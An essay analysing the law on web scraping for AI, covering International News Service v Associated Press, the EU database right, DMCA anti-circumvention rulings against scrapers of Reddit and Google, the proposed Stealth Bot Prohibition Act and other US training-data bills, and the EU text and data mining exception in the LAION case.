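American law once came closer to protecting information itself. During the First World War, the International News Service (INS) copied war reports from Associated Press bulletins and early editions of East Coast newspapers, then telegraphed the news to its customers. Because of the time difference, INS papers in the West could print the news as early as the Associated Press's members there. Copyright was little help to the Associated Press, because INS often rewrote the reports and nobody could own the facts in them.

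In *International News Service v Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court stopped International News Service (INS) from copying and selling Associated Press news. It held that news was "quasi property" between competitors while it was still fresh, and that INS was trying to "reap where it has not sown". The public remained free to repeat the news. Justice Brandeis dissented. He thought courts were "ill-equipped" to investigate what limits a property right in news should have, and would have left the matter to the legislature.

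This rule would suit a newspaper whose morning scoop appears in a chatbot's answer minutes later, but little of it survives. In 1938 the Supreme Court ended the general federal common law on which the decision rested, leaving each state to decide whether to keep the rule. The Copyright Act of 1976 then displaced most state claims over copying. In 1997 the federal appeals court in New York allowed a narrow exception for "hot news". The claimant must have gathered time-sensitive information at a cost, and a direct competitor must be free riding on that work. The free riding must also weaken the incentive to gather the information so much that the service might disappear or get much worse.

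In 2011 the same court rejected a claim by banks against a website that published their stock recommendations before the banks wanted them public. The website was reporting what the banks had recommended, which the judges saw as different from INS passing off another agency's work as its own. A company whose chatbot names the newspaper it took a story from could make a similar argument. A newspaper would also have to show that chatbots threaten its ability to report, separately from everything else that has reduced its income. Some newspapers may be able to show this, but it is far more than *INS* required.

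### Databases in Europe

The European Union protects databases by statute. Its 1996 directive gives the maker of a database a 15-year right if it invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, even if the contents are not original. The maker can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part, and from repeatedly taking small parts in a way that unreasonably damages its interests.

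eBay would have had a much easier case in Europe. In *Innoweb v Wegener* (2013), the EU's highest court ruled against a search engine for used cars that passed each user's query on to a car advertising site. This resembles the method that eBay had wanted Bidder's Edge to use, so in Europe even searching on demand can infringe. In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), the court added that a database's maker has to show a risk to its chance of recovering its investment, which is a test of business harm that American trespass law leaves out.

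The European Court of Justice held in 2004 that only money spent on finding, checking or presenting existing data counts towards the EU database right. A newspaper therefore can't rely on the cost of writing its articles. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, which excludes most of the largest American platforms.

Contracts can restrict scraping more in Europe than Alsup would allow in California. PR Aviation, which ran a website comparing air fares, took flight data from Ryanair's site after ticking a box to accept terms that banned commercial scraping. The Dutch courts found that neither copyright nor the database right protected the data. PR Aviation argued that the ban was invalid because the EU's database directive guarantees lawful users certain freedoms that no contract can remove. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU court held that these freedoms apply only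 to databases the directive protects, so Ryanair could restrict the use of its data by contract, subject to national law.

Oddly, a company with an unprotected database can therefore impose stricter terms than one whose database the law protects. The EU court let the parties agree on restrictions where the law gave no protection, whereas Alsup reasoned that Congress had left likes and user names free for everyone to use and that X could not take that freedom away. Ryanair also had a much clearer agreement than X, because PR Aviation had ticked the box accepting its terms.

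### After the copy has left the server

Judge Whyte's order barred Bidder's Edge from sending robots to eBay, but left it free to use eBay's listings if it got them another way. Trespass and computer-access law cover how someone gets access to a site. They can protect the site from a crawler that overloads it or from someone who breaks in, but they give its owner no general control over a model trained on the copied content.

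A contract can restrict how material is used after it is collected, but it binds only those who accepted its terms. An AI company that downloads a ready-made data set may never have visited the sites in it. Chatbots also answer from copies that another company's search crawler collected. In both cases, the site owner may have no contract claim against the company that profits from the material, only one against the collector if it accepted the site's terms.

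Property and contract law protect a publisher best when it takes everything off the open web and puts it behind a login. Visitors then have to accept the terms, and a crawler that gets in without permission risks breaking computer-access law. But people who arrive from a search engine would find a login page instead of the article, and many would leave.

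## Whether ignoring robots.txt breaks US law

Most publishers would rather let people read their pages without a login but keep crawlers out. They can post a request in a robots.txt file, which doesn't block crawlers, or use bot detection to try to block them. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law against breaking digital locks, might make it illegal to bypass either one. So far, judges have held that ignoring robots.txt doesn't violate section 1201, but that tricking a bot detector may well violate it.

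### What counts as a lock

Section 1201 forbids anyone to "circumvent" a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, or to supply tools or services for doing so. A separate part covers tools that defeat copy protection, which lets people open a work but stops them from copying it.

Under the statutory definitions quoted in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025), a measure "effectively" controls access if, in normal operation, it requires people to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is an example of such information. Circumvention includes decrypting a work, or avoiding or bypassing the measure, without the owner's authority. "Effectively" can't mean that the measure has to be hard to beat, since a measure that someone had circumvented would then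 never count.

The Act keeps fair use as a defence to copyright infringement, but circumvention is a separate wrong, and courts have generally not accepted fair use as a defence to it. A company whose training is fair use could therefore still owe damages for using circumvention to get the pages.

Appeals courts disagree about whether circumventing an access control must be connected to copyright infringement to be illegal. The Federal Circuit required some connection in 2004, in a dispute over garage door openers. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit refused to require one in *MDY v Blizzard*, a case about a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. An AI company whose training is fair use therefore faces a greater risk of liability for circumvention in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies.

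Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and owners generally don't need to have registered their copyright. Bloggers and small sites would therefore be able to make a far more serious legal threat against crawler operators than they can in an ordinary copyright case.

### A sign on a lawn

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, IGN and Mashable, sued OpenAI in 2025. It said that OpenAI had scraped its sites despite instructions in its robots.txt files for OpenAI's crawler to stay out. Judge Sidney Stein, who is also hearing *The New York Times*'s case, dismissed the section 1201 claim on 15 December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler can load the page just by "impertinently disregarding the request" (quoted in Sookman (2025), *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). Stein also held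 that OpenAI had not circumvented anything and had at most disregarded instructions (*Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, Eric Goldman's blog).

Ziff Davis asked to replead its claim with stronger allegations. It said that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default and that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to use the file against its crawler, GPTBot. It also alleged that OpenAI had reprogrammed GPTBot to ignore the file after employees found that obeying it hindered their work.

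Stein refused three days after his first ruling. He reasoned that, even if all this was true, robots.txt stops a crawler only if its maker has chosen to make it read and obey the file. Any other crawler gets the page, including one whose maker has never heard of robots.txt.

This is probably the right reading of the statute, although it treats a company that promised to follow robots.txt and then ignored it no worse than one that never promised. If Ziff Davis's account is true, its complaint is about a broken promise, which fits contract or consumer protection law better than a law against bypassing technical barriers. Ignoring robots.txt could also count against a company in a fair use case, to the extent that good faith still matters there.

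### A door that recognises people

Bot detection is harder to compare to a sign. In January 2025 Google launched SearchGuard, which sends each browser it doesn't recognise a small program that requests information about the browser. An ordinary browser supplies this without the user noticing. Software that sends queries in bulk usually fails the test and gets no results.

SerpApi, a Texas company, sells automated access to Google's search results. According to Google, SerpApi made its automated queries look like they came from people, solved the challenge set by Google's SearchGuard once, and then shared the pass with other machines around the world.

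Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other scraping companies in New York in October 2025. Reddit's site has barriers to scraping, such as limits on how many requests one address can make. The defendants allegedly avoided them by copying excerpts of Reddit posts from Google's results. Reddit (2025) told the court that Perplexity's citations of its site had increased fortyfold after it told Perplexity to stop scraping. Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing ‘Data Scraper’ Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025) describes how Reddit set a trap by publishing a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl. Within hours, Perplexity's answers included the post's content.

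SerpApi argued that SearchGuard can't control access to results that anyone with a browser can read. Judge Paul Engelmayer disagreed on 31 July 2026 and let most of the section 1201 claims go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) quotes his comparison of SearchGuard to a facial-recognition system that opens a home's door to residents but not to visitors. The comparison favors Reddit, because a home keeps almost everyone out, while Google's results are open to everyone except machines. But the statutory definition depends on what a visitor has to do to get in, however many people can do it.

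SerpApi also argued that the excerpts were too short to be protected by copyright. Engelmayer replied that the rule against protecting short phrases covers names, titles and slogans of up to about four words, and that some of these excerpts ran to several sentences.

Perplexity argued that it had only bought scraped data. It complained of a "daisy chain" of steps between itself and any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). The judge held that Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity itself circumvented SearchGuard, by running the queries and setting their parameters. A company that buys a finished data set and has no say in how the seller collects it would have a better defence.

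Section 1201 also helped Reddit with a problem X had faced, which is that users own most of the posts. The section lets "any person injured" by a violation sue, and Reddit could cite lost licence fees and tens of thousands of posts and comments of its own. It could also cite users who delete posts about their health or relationships and expect those posts to disappear.

Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's state-law claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment, holding that federal copyright law displaced them, although Judge Thompson had reached the opposite result on similar claims against Anthropic. Engelmayer also dismissed the claim about copy protection, because SearchGuard does not control what people do with a page once they have it. He did not decide whether circumvention has to be connected to infringement, because he thought Reddit had alleged a connection.

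### Google's own lawsuit

Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025, relying only on section 1201, and has lost twice. SerpApi calculated that the minimum damages, based on Google's count of violations, would have been $7.06 trillion.

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's case against SerpApi on 20 July 2026, although she agreed with Google that disguising automated queries as human ones can be circumvention and that a company doesn't have to own the copyright to sue. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* explains her two reasons. First, many search results contain no copyrighted material, so SearchGuard does not control access to a protected work when it guards them. That part of the ruling was final. Second, other results include images that Google licenses for the information panels beside its links, but Google had not shown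 that the owners authorised SearchGuard to protect them. MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit* reports that SerpApi had argued that "throwing a protected pebble on a beach" did not give Google control of the whole beach.

Google tried again in August, claiming authority from its agreement with Reddit, two agreements with companies it didn't name, and its own privacy policy. SerpApi (2026) answered that Google had not quoted any relevant terms from the agreements. A duty to prevent "unauthorized access", for instance, might only mean keeping hackers out of Google's internal servers. Google's examples of protected content were photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays. SerpApi pointed out that the Ruth photograph dates from 1921 and is in the public domain, and that Google had not shown that anyone still owned the copyright in the Mays photograph,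 from 1951.

On 9 November Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four sources of authority, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint again, or the dismissal would become final. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that Gonzalez Rogers has not ruled that SerpApi's scraping is lawful.

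SearchGuard may therefore count as a legally protected lock when Reddit sues over it but not when Google does. One reason is that Reddit described the restrictions in its agreement with Google and its duty to prevent unauthorised access, while Google, according to SerpApi, relied on a quotation from Reddit's complaint. Better drafting may not solve Google's other problem, which is that to win, it has to argue that its results are full of other people's copyrighted work. That argument is awkward for Google because it copies the web itself. Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge said Google had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner", Novaknown reports.

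A newspaper would have neither problem. It usually owns its articles, so it can authorise its own bot detection, and every article is a protected work. The publishers who complain most about AI crawlers are therefore better placed to use section 1201 than Google.

### A $75 million verdict about names and logos

In *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026*, Law360 (2026) suggested that "a major verdict" under the Act could hint at what is to come in AI litigation. It almost certainly meant the $75.3 million that a Connecticut jury awarded Post University in March against the parent company of Course Hero, a website where students share study materials. The jury found that Course Hero had replaced the university's name and copyright notices on documents with its own logos, which section 1202 of the Act forbids. The case did not concern access controls.

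The size of the award depended heavily on the choice of claim. Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026) reports that the jury counted 3,015 violations and awarded the maximum of $25,000 for each. For ordinary infringement of five registered works, it awarded $114.85. Section 1202 doesn't require registration either, so website owners could try to use it against AI companies whose software strips out bylines and copyright notices before training. They would also have to prove that the company knew, or had reason to know, that removing the information would encourage or conceal infringement. That is easier to show against a site that put its own logo on the documents than against a company that discards bylines along with menus and advertisements. It is harder still if training is fair use.

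### Where the line falls

| Barrier | What an ordinary crawler gets | Does getting around it break section 1201? |
|---|---|---|
| Request in robots.txt | The page | No, according to Stein |
| Bot detection | Usually nothing | Possibly, if it protects copyrighted work with the owner's authority |
| Login | Nothing | Generally yes, though courts disagree about borrowed passwords |
| Paywall that withholds the article | A preview | Probably |
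| Paywall that sends the article but covers it up | The full text | Probably not, on Stein's reasoning |

So far, the judges have distinguished between asking a crawler to stay away and refusing to send it the page. This distinction is still tentative, because Stein, Engelmayer and Gonzalez Rogers are trial judges who were deciding whether a claim could go ahead if the allegations were true. None of them decided whether a limit on the number of requests is enough by itself. A site with such a limit does refuse pages, but only after serving many others to the same visitor.

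A login is the clearest access control on the list, but whether getting past it counts as circumvention can depend on the method. In 2004 a federal judge in New York held that using someone else's valid password was not circumvention, because the login had worked as designed. A judge in California disagreed in 2010. Ross, which tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login, might have won or lost on this point depending on the court.

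Disguised crawlers, like those that Seiden and colleagues found behind some chatbots, face the most legal risk. Using a disguise to pass a site's test of its visitors looks much like what SerpApi allegedly did, but if the site has no test, the disguise doesn't get around anything.

If higher courts accept Engelmayer's view, website owners will get much of the control that the California Supreme Court refused them in *Hamidi*. A publisher could shut out any crawler by adding a bot detector, without proving harm to its server, and the crawler's operator might have no fair use defence. This would apply to academics as well as OpenAI, as long as the pages contained some copyrighted text.

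### Better signals and paid access

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on AI preferences in early 2025. The group is drafting a common vocabulary that site owners could use to tell crawlers which uses they allow, such as search but not training. Owners would put these preferences in robots.txt or send them with each page. The group had planned to finish by August 2025, but at the end of the year it was still arguing about how to define the uses.

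A standard of this kind would remove the excuse that robots.txt is too vague, but a crawler could still load the page without reading the preference, so section 1201 would not apply under Stein's reasoning. The standard could have a much greater legal effect in Europe, where the law lets rights holders opt out of some copying with a machine-readable notice.

Pay-per-crawl systems go further by withholding the page until the crawler agrees to pay. Cloudflare began a private test of one in July 2025. The publisher sets a price per request, and a crawler that asks for a page gets the price and a "payment required" error code. A company that got past such a system by posing as a human reader would be in roughly SerpApi's position.

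These systems have two weaknesses. A site can charge only the bots it recognises, which is one reason publishers want Congress to make bots identify themselves. Charging per page also works better for retrieval than for training, because a company may fetch the same article many times for retrieval but may need it only once for training. A publisher that has set a price can at least show a court how much money it lost from an unpaid visit. The price may also help the publisher in a fair use case in New York, where, under *Texaco*, lost licence fees count against the copier.

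## Congress and the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

Website owners can't charge or sue a crawler's operator if they don't know who the operator is, and many operators disguise their crawlers. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require crawlers to identify themselves and state their purpose. Other bills would make AI companies disclose what they trained on, or make them liable for training without consent. None of these bills is law, and the White House has asked Congress to leave fair use to the courts.

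### What the bill forbids

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a "bot" as any software that accesses a website. A bot is a "stealth bot" if it fails to identify itself or to disclose its purpose. To identify itself, it must send an accurate user-agent string, a line of text sent with each page request that names the program. To disclose its purpose, it must tell the site, when it requests the content, what its operator plans to do with it, such as search indexing, training or retrieval.

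The bill would make using a stealth bot illegal only in some cases. The first of its two prohibitions applies only if the bot accesses a site in a way that is "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" the site's technical or commercial operation. The second forbids anyone to intentionally disguise a bot as a person if the bot's use is "in connection with a generative AI model or service", even if it causes no harm.

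The first prohibition also covers anyone who directs a stealth bot or causes someone else to deploy it, so an AI company could be liable for a scraper it hired. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, advises companies that buy web data to ask how the seller collected it, as well as whether it was public.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, could ask a court to stop a violation and impose a penalty of up to $53,000, a limit that would rise with inflation. State officials could also sue, including to seek compensation for their residents. The bill gives publishers no right to sue.

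The bill doesn't specify what counts as one violation. If every request counts, 1,000 disguised requests could cost up to $53 million. If a whole crawling operation counts once, the maximum penalty would be $53,000, which wouldn't deter a large AI company. The bill also doesn't define "burden", and it gives the FTC no power to issue regulations that could settle either point, though its section on state lawsuits refers to such regulations. Judges would have to work out both, so even this new statute would leave much of the law to the courts.

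The bill leaves all other federal and state law as it is, including copyright. It does not require a crawler's operator to obey robots.txt, ask permission or pay. Google would have to disclose that its main crawler serves both search and AI, but publishers still couldn't block the crawler's AI use without also blocking its search use.

### Why publishers want names

The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for publishers, wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. In late September, the group brought more than 300 publishing executives, including some from Condé Nast and Hearst, to Washington to lobby for the bill, Guaglione (2026) reports in *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’*.

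Publishers have tried to block unwanted bots themselves. *Stop the Bad Bots*, an op-ed in the San Saba News, compares this to Whac-a-Mole because the bots pass for human readers. Some send their requests through "residential proxies", which are devices in people's homes, so the traffic seems to come from many households. A site that blocks all those addresses may also block real readers.

Existing law rarely prohibits the disguise itself. Judge Stein held that ignoring robots.txt does not violate section 1201, and a disguise doesn't circumvent anything if the site doesn't test its visitors. Under *Hamidi*, a site that sues for trespass has to show harm to its server, and the cost of blocking doesn't count. A contract claim works only against someone who accepted the site's terms. The bill would make it illegal to disguise a bot as a person for generative AI, even if the bot put no noticeable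 load on the server and the site had no bot detector.

The first prohibition could fill another gap, because it covers burdens on a site's "commercial operation". Publishers could argue that this includes lost readers and advertising, which trespass law does not cover. But the bill refers to how a bot accesses a site, and a judge might decide that this covers how the bot crawls, not what a chatbot later does with the site's articles.

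Publishers also want bots to identify themselves because it would make publishers' other tools work better. A site can block a named bot at the server, which is more effective than a request in robots.txt, or charge its operator for each page. If the operator then disguised the bot as a human reader, it would risk a penalty. The alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* calls this a first step towards a working market for content.

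The bill would be hardest to enforce against the operators who hide best. A large American AI company would probably comply, but a scraping company abroad might not, and the FTC would first have to find it. Seiden and colleagues traced some chatbots' answers back to disguised visitors, and a similar experiment could be one way to gather evidence.

The alliance also says the bill would create one national standard while states are writing their own rules. Legislators in Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah have proposed transparency rules, and New York's legislature has passed a similar bill. But the alliance's claim seems to conflict with the federal bill's text, which preserves every right and remedy under state law. A crawler's operator might therefore have to comply with both the federal act and a stricter state law.

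### The objections

The bill's opponents mostly accept that publishers have a problem. The Internet Archive (2026), a nonprofit that preserves web pages, says aggressive AI bots strain its own servers too. Opponents mainly object that the bill targets anonymity, which has good uses.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation gives the example of The Markup, a news site that investigated whether Amazon ranked its own brands above better-rated products. The Markup's crawlers identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers so that they would receive the same pages as a shopper. ProPublica, another news organisation, used a tool that imitated an Amazon customer to show that Amazon steered people towards more expensive products. If these tools had disclosed their purpose, Amazon could have blocked them or shown them different pages.

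The federal bill would probably have allowed both investigations. Neither seems to have involved generative AI, and a few automated searches are unlikely to burden Amazon. Amazon also couldn't have sued under the bill. But reporters increasingly use AI to sort what they collect, and a disguised crawler that feeds pages to a chatbot may well count as "in connection with" a generative AI service. The bill has no exception for journalism, research and security testing, and adding one would meet most of this objection.

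Much of the criticism was originally aimed at New York's bill, which is in one respect harsher than the federal bill. Bailey and Vartanian (2026) explain in *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots* that it would let a news publisher obtain a subpoena to unmask a crawler's operator without showing any harm. But the New York bill covers only news sites, and it still needed the governor's approval when civil society groups asked her to veto it in August. EFF has since opposed the federal bill too. Daly and Noble (2026) object in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots* that it would unmask all bots, good and bad.

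Archives fear that publishers will block any bot they can recognise. Techdirt reports that more than 340 local news sites already limit the Internet Archive's access. Major publishers that did so earlier feared that AI companies would scrape the archived copies. This shows that a harmless crawler can lose access because it identifies itself. It also suggests that the bill would change little for the Internet Archive, which these sites can already recognise. Small research projects whose crawlers now go unnoticed could lose more access.

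Bailey, who works at the Internet Archive, and Vartanian also argue that identifying a crawler doesn't slow it down. Under New York's bill, a company could give its name and then request pages 10,000 times a minute. This is true, but a site that knows which bot is responsible can limit or block it. EFF prefers technical measures against aggressive crawling. These work well against a bot that uses a few IP addresses but badly against one that spreads its requests over thousands of home internet connections, so they can't fully replace identification.

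Another of Bailey and Vartanian's examples is weaker. *The Wall Street Journal* scraped financial disclosures by about 12,000 senior federal employees and found that many had traded shares in industries their agencies regulated. The investigation needed automated collection, but it may not have needed anonymity.

Critics of the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act base their constitutional argument on *Lamont v Postmaster General*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people identify themselves before they could receive certain political publications. The comparison is only partial, because the bill applies regardless of a page's content and allows anonymous crawling that neither burdens a site nor disguises a bot as a person for generative AI. Their objection that the bill is vague is stronger, because a researcher who can't tell what counts as a burden may decide not to collect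 the data.

The bill could also affect competition. Brown points out that retailers collect rivals' prices and travel services gather information from many sites. Once a site can recognise every bot, it can easily turn away competitors while letting in Google, whose search traffic it needs. A new AI company without licences would probably be refused too. Publishers can reply that they can't sell access to content that anyone can take for free. That is a good argument for a newspaper but a weaker one for a shop that wants to prevent price comparisons.

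In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the AI assistant as the customer's tool. The bill expressly includes AI agents, so a company could be liable if its assistant deliberately passes for a human shopper, even if the customer asked it to shop.

### Bills about training data

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would let publishers see who is crawling their sites now, but not which works companies have already used to train their models. Two other bills cover training data. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a company's training records to find out whether it used their work. The CLEAR Act would require companies to disclose the works they used without being asked.

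Under the CLEAR Act, anyone who used a data set to train or release a generative model would have to send the head of the Copyright Office a notice summarising every copyrighted work in the data set. The Office would publish these notices in a database. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Copyright Is Three Problems and Your Contract Covers One*, notes that the duty covers only registered works and sound recordings made before 1972. Most blogs and forum posts would therefore not appear in the database. Under the TRAIN Act, each blogger or forum poster would instead have to suspect a company and then pursue its records, and a subpoena costs more than the typical blog post could earn in licence fees.

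Neither bill would make training illegal. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would go much further and make companies liable for training on copyrighted works without consent. Senator Josh Hawley, one of its sponsors, held a hearing on the subject in July 2025. The lawyer Maxwell Pritt testified that AI companies were committing "the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history" (Giella 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). The bill would give copyright owners most of what they have been seeking in court, but it would also settle by statute a question that now depends heavily on the facts of each case.

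| Bill | Main effect | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915) | Crawlers must disclose identity and purpose | Introduced in the House in July and the Senate in November 2026; not passed |
| TRAIN Act (S. 2455, H.R. 7209) | Owners can demand training records | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in January 2026; not passed |
| CLEAR Act (S. 3813) | Companies must file summaries of works used | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026; not passed |
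| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367) | Liability for training without consent | Introduced in the Senate in 2025; not passed |

The House sent the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, and Brown found no further action by late September. Senators Roger Wicker, a Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version on 18 November with the support of 131 organisations, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). That left the Senate only a few weeks to act before the end of this Congress.

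### What the White House wants

In March 2026 the White House published a framework of recommendations for AI legislation. It says that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, but acknowledges that others disagree and supports letting the courts decide. It adds that Congress "should not take any actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the fair use question. The administration later tried to influence the courts' decision itself when the Justice Department argued for fair use in the OpenAI case.

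A liability bill would conflict directly with this request. Part of the draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would too, because it would also make companies liable for some training. Senator Marsha Blackburn released that draft two days before the framework. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would not change fair use. The TRAIN and CLEAR Acts would produce evidence for lawsuits but would not determine how judges rule.

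The framework suggests that Congress consider voluntary or collective licensing, in which copyright owners could negotiate with AI companies "without incurring antitrust liability". Competing publishers who agree on a price can break antitrust law. Protection from that risk would help small publishers most, since no AI company is likely to negotiate with thousands of them separately.

But the companies could still refuse to pay. If training is fair use, they don't need a licence for it, and publishers would mainly be selling access to new or paywalled articles. Brinsa notes that the Justice Department, in its brief, expects that market to survive. Collective licensing would probably bring in more money from retrieval than from training, unless the courts rule against the AI companies.

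### Prospects for the next Congress

*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a report that the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service updated on 17 November 2026, sets out the choices for Congress, which can define when AI training is fair use, impose liability or require disclosure, or wait while courts decide more cases. The report cites a survey that counted more than 150 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States.

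If Congress requires licences, it will also have to decide how they should work. The options include collecting societies like those in music, compulsory licences, and a system that lets owners opt out. The Congressional Research Service reports that scholars disagree about whether collecting societies would be practical for training data. The Copyright Office has reservations about both compulsory licences and opt-outs.

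Members of Congress have shown more interest in some other copyright problems. On 30 June 2026 a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "A Midlife Crisis? IP and the Internet After 40". Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026) describes concern in both parties about online piracy and unauthorised AI replicas of people. Witnesses and members wanted to update the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act, partly because the Act works badly against foreign piracy sites. A law against those sites would do little about an American company that crawls openly available pages.

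A new Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that the current one hasn't passed. McQue (2026) reports in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* that AI regulation will be a priority for Democrats, but that they face strong opposition from the Trump administration. According to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, called on AI companies in September to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately. Both were responding to warnings about the dangers of AI, and attention to those dangers may leave Congress less time for copyright.

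The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act probably has a better chance of passing than the liability bill, because it has sponsors from both parties in both chambers and avoids the fair use question. Judge Stein's ruling in the OpenAI case could change the prospects of the other bills. If he rules against OpenAI, AI companies may ask Congress for a compulsory licence, as makers of piano rolls did when they feared losing access to new music. If OpenAI wins, AI companies will have much less reason to accept such a licence, and publishers will have to persuade Congress to make them pay for a use that a court has just allowed.

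## The EU's text and data mining exception and Like Company v Google

In 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, the European Union passed a copyright directive that lets companies copy works for computer analysis unless the owner objects. The directive also gives press publishers a separate right over online uses of their articles. European judges now have to work out how these rules apply to AI, and they can't add exceptions to the closed list in EU copyright law.

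The first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, came from Hungary and concerned the article about Kozsó's dolphins. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court's judges that EU law generally allows training but that retrieval can infringe a publisher's right. An Advocate General proposes answers to the judges, who don't have to follow them. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation, and the Court had not ruled by early December.

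### What the directive permits and protects

The EU's copyright directive, which sets out what each member state's own law must achieve, defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to find patterns, trends and other information.

Article 3 allows universities, other research organisations, libraries and museums to copy works they have lawful access to and mine them for scientific research. Owners can't opt out, even by contract.

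Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works to mine them for any purpose, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving this use, which for material on the open web requires a method such as "machine-readable means". An opt-out removes the exception, so copying the work for mining infringes unless the company has a licence or fits another exception.

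Article 15 gives press publishers based in the EU the exclusive right to copy their publications and make them available to the public, which they can enforce only against online services. It doesn't cover links, private use by individuals, or "individual words or very short extracts". A publisher can rely on it without owning the copyright in the articles. The right lasts two years from the January after publication. Like Company's right in the dolphin article therefore ran out at the end of 2025, though the company can still sue over earlier uses.

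### Whether the drafters had generative AI in mind

The European Commission's original 2016 proposal had a mining exception only for research. The Parliament and the member states added Article 4 during the negotiations. The directive's preamble lists government services, business decisions and the development of new technologies among the uses of mining. Axel Voss, the German politician who led the Parliament's work on the directive, has since said that it was not conceived for generative AI models.

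The definition of mining isn't limited to a particular technology, and a program that adjusts a model by looking for patterns in text easily fits it. The better argument for excluding training concerns the exception's purpose. Someone who mines a million medical papers for drug interactions learns something about the papers, while a language model can produce text that competes with the works it was trained on. The German judges who ruled against Grundig in 1955 gave the purpose of an old exception more weight than its wording, and a court that reasoned the same way could exclude training from Article 4.

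That argument has been much weaker since 2024, when the EU adopted its AI Act. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. This duty would make little sense if Article 4 never covered training. By 2024 the legislature accepted that AI companies would rely on the exception, whatever it had expected in 2019.

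### What a machine can read

LAION, a nonprofit in Hamburg, published a data set of nearly six billion links to images, each with a text description. Developers used it to train image generators. LAION's software downloaded each picture to check that it matched its description. One was by the photographer Robert Kneschke, and a picture agency was showing a watermarked preview of it on a website whose terms, written in ordinary English, banned automated programs.

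Kneschke sued, and the Hamburg Regional Court ruled against him in September 2024. It held that LAION was doing scientific research, so the German version of Article 3 applied and an opt-out made no difference. But the judges added that they were inclined to treat the agency's terms as machine-readable, because they thought it would be inconsistent to let companies build ever better text-reading models under the exception and then excuse them from using such models to read an opt-out.

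In December 2025, the appeal court in Hamburg also ruled against Kneschke, but it was stricter about opt-outs. It assessed his opt-out by the technology available when LAION copied the picture in 2021, and held that Kneschke had not shown that software could then reliably recognise and act on a ban in plain English. LAION could therefore rely on Article 4 as well as Article 3. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

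On this reasoning, the same sentence on a website could be an invalid opt-out in 2021 and a valid one in 2026. This is a reasonable reading of "machine-readable", but publishers cannot tell from the law alone whether their terms count as a valid opt-out. Neither Hamburg ruling was directly about training, since LAION only compiled the data set.

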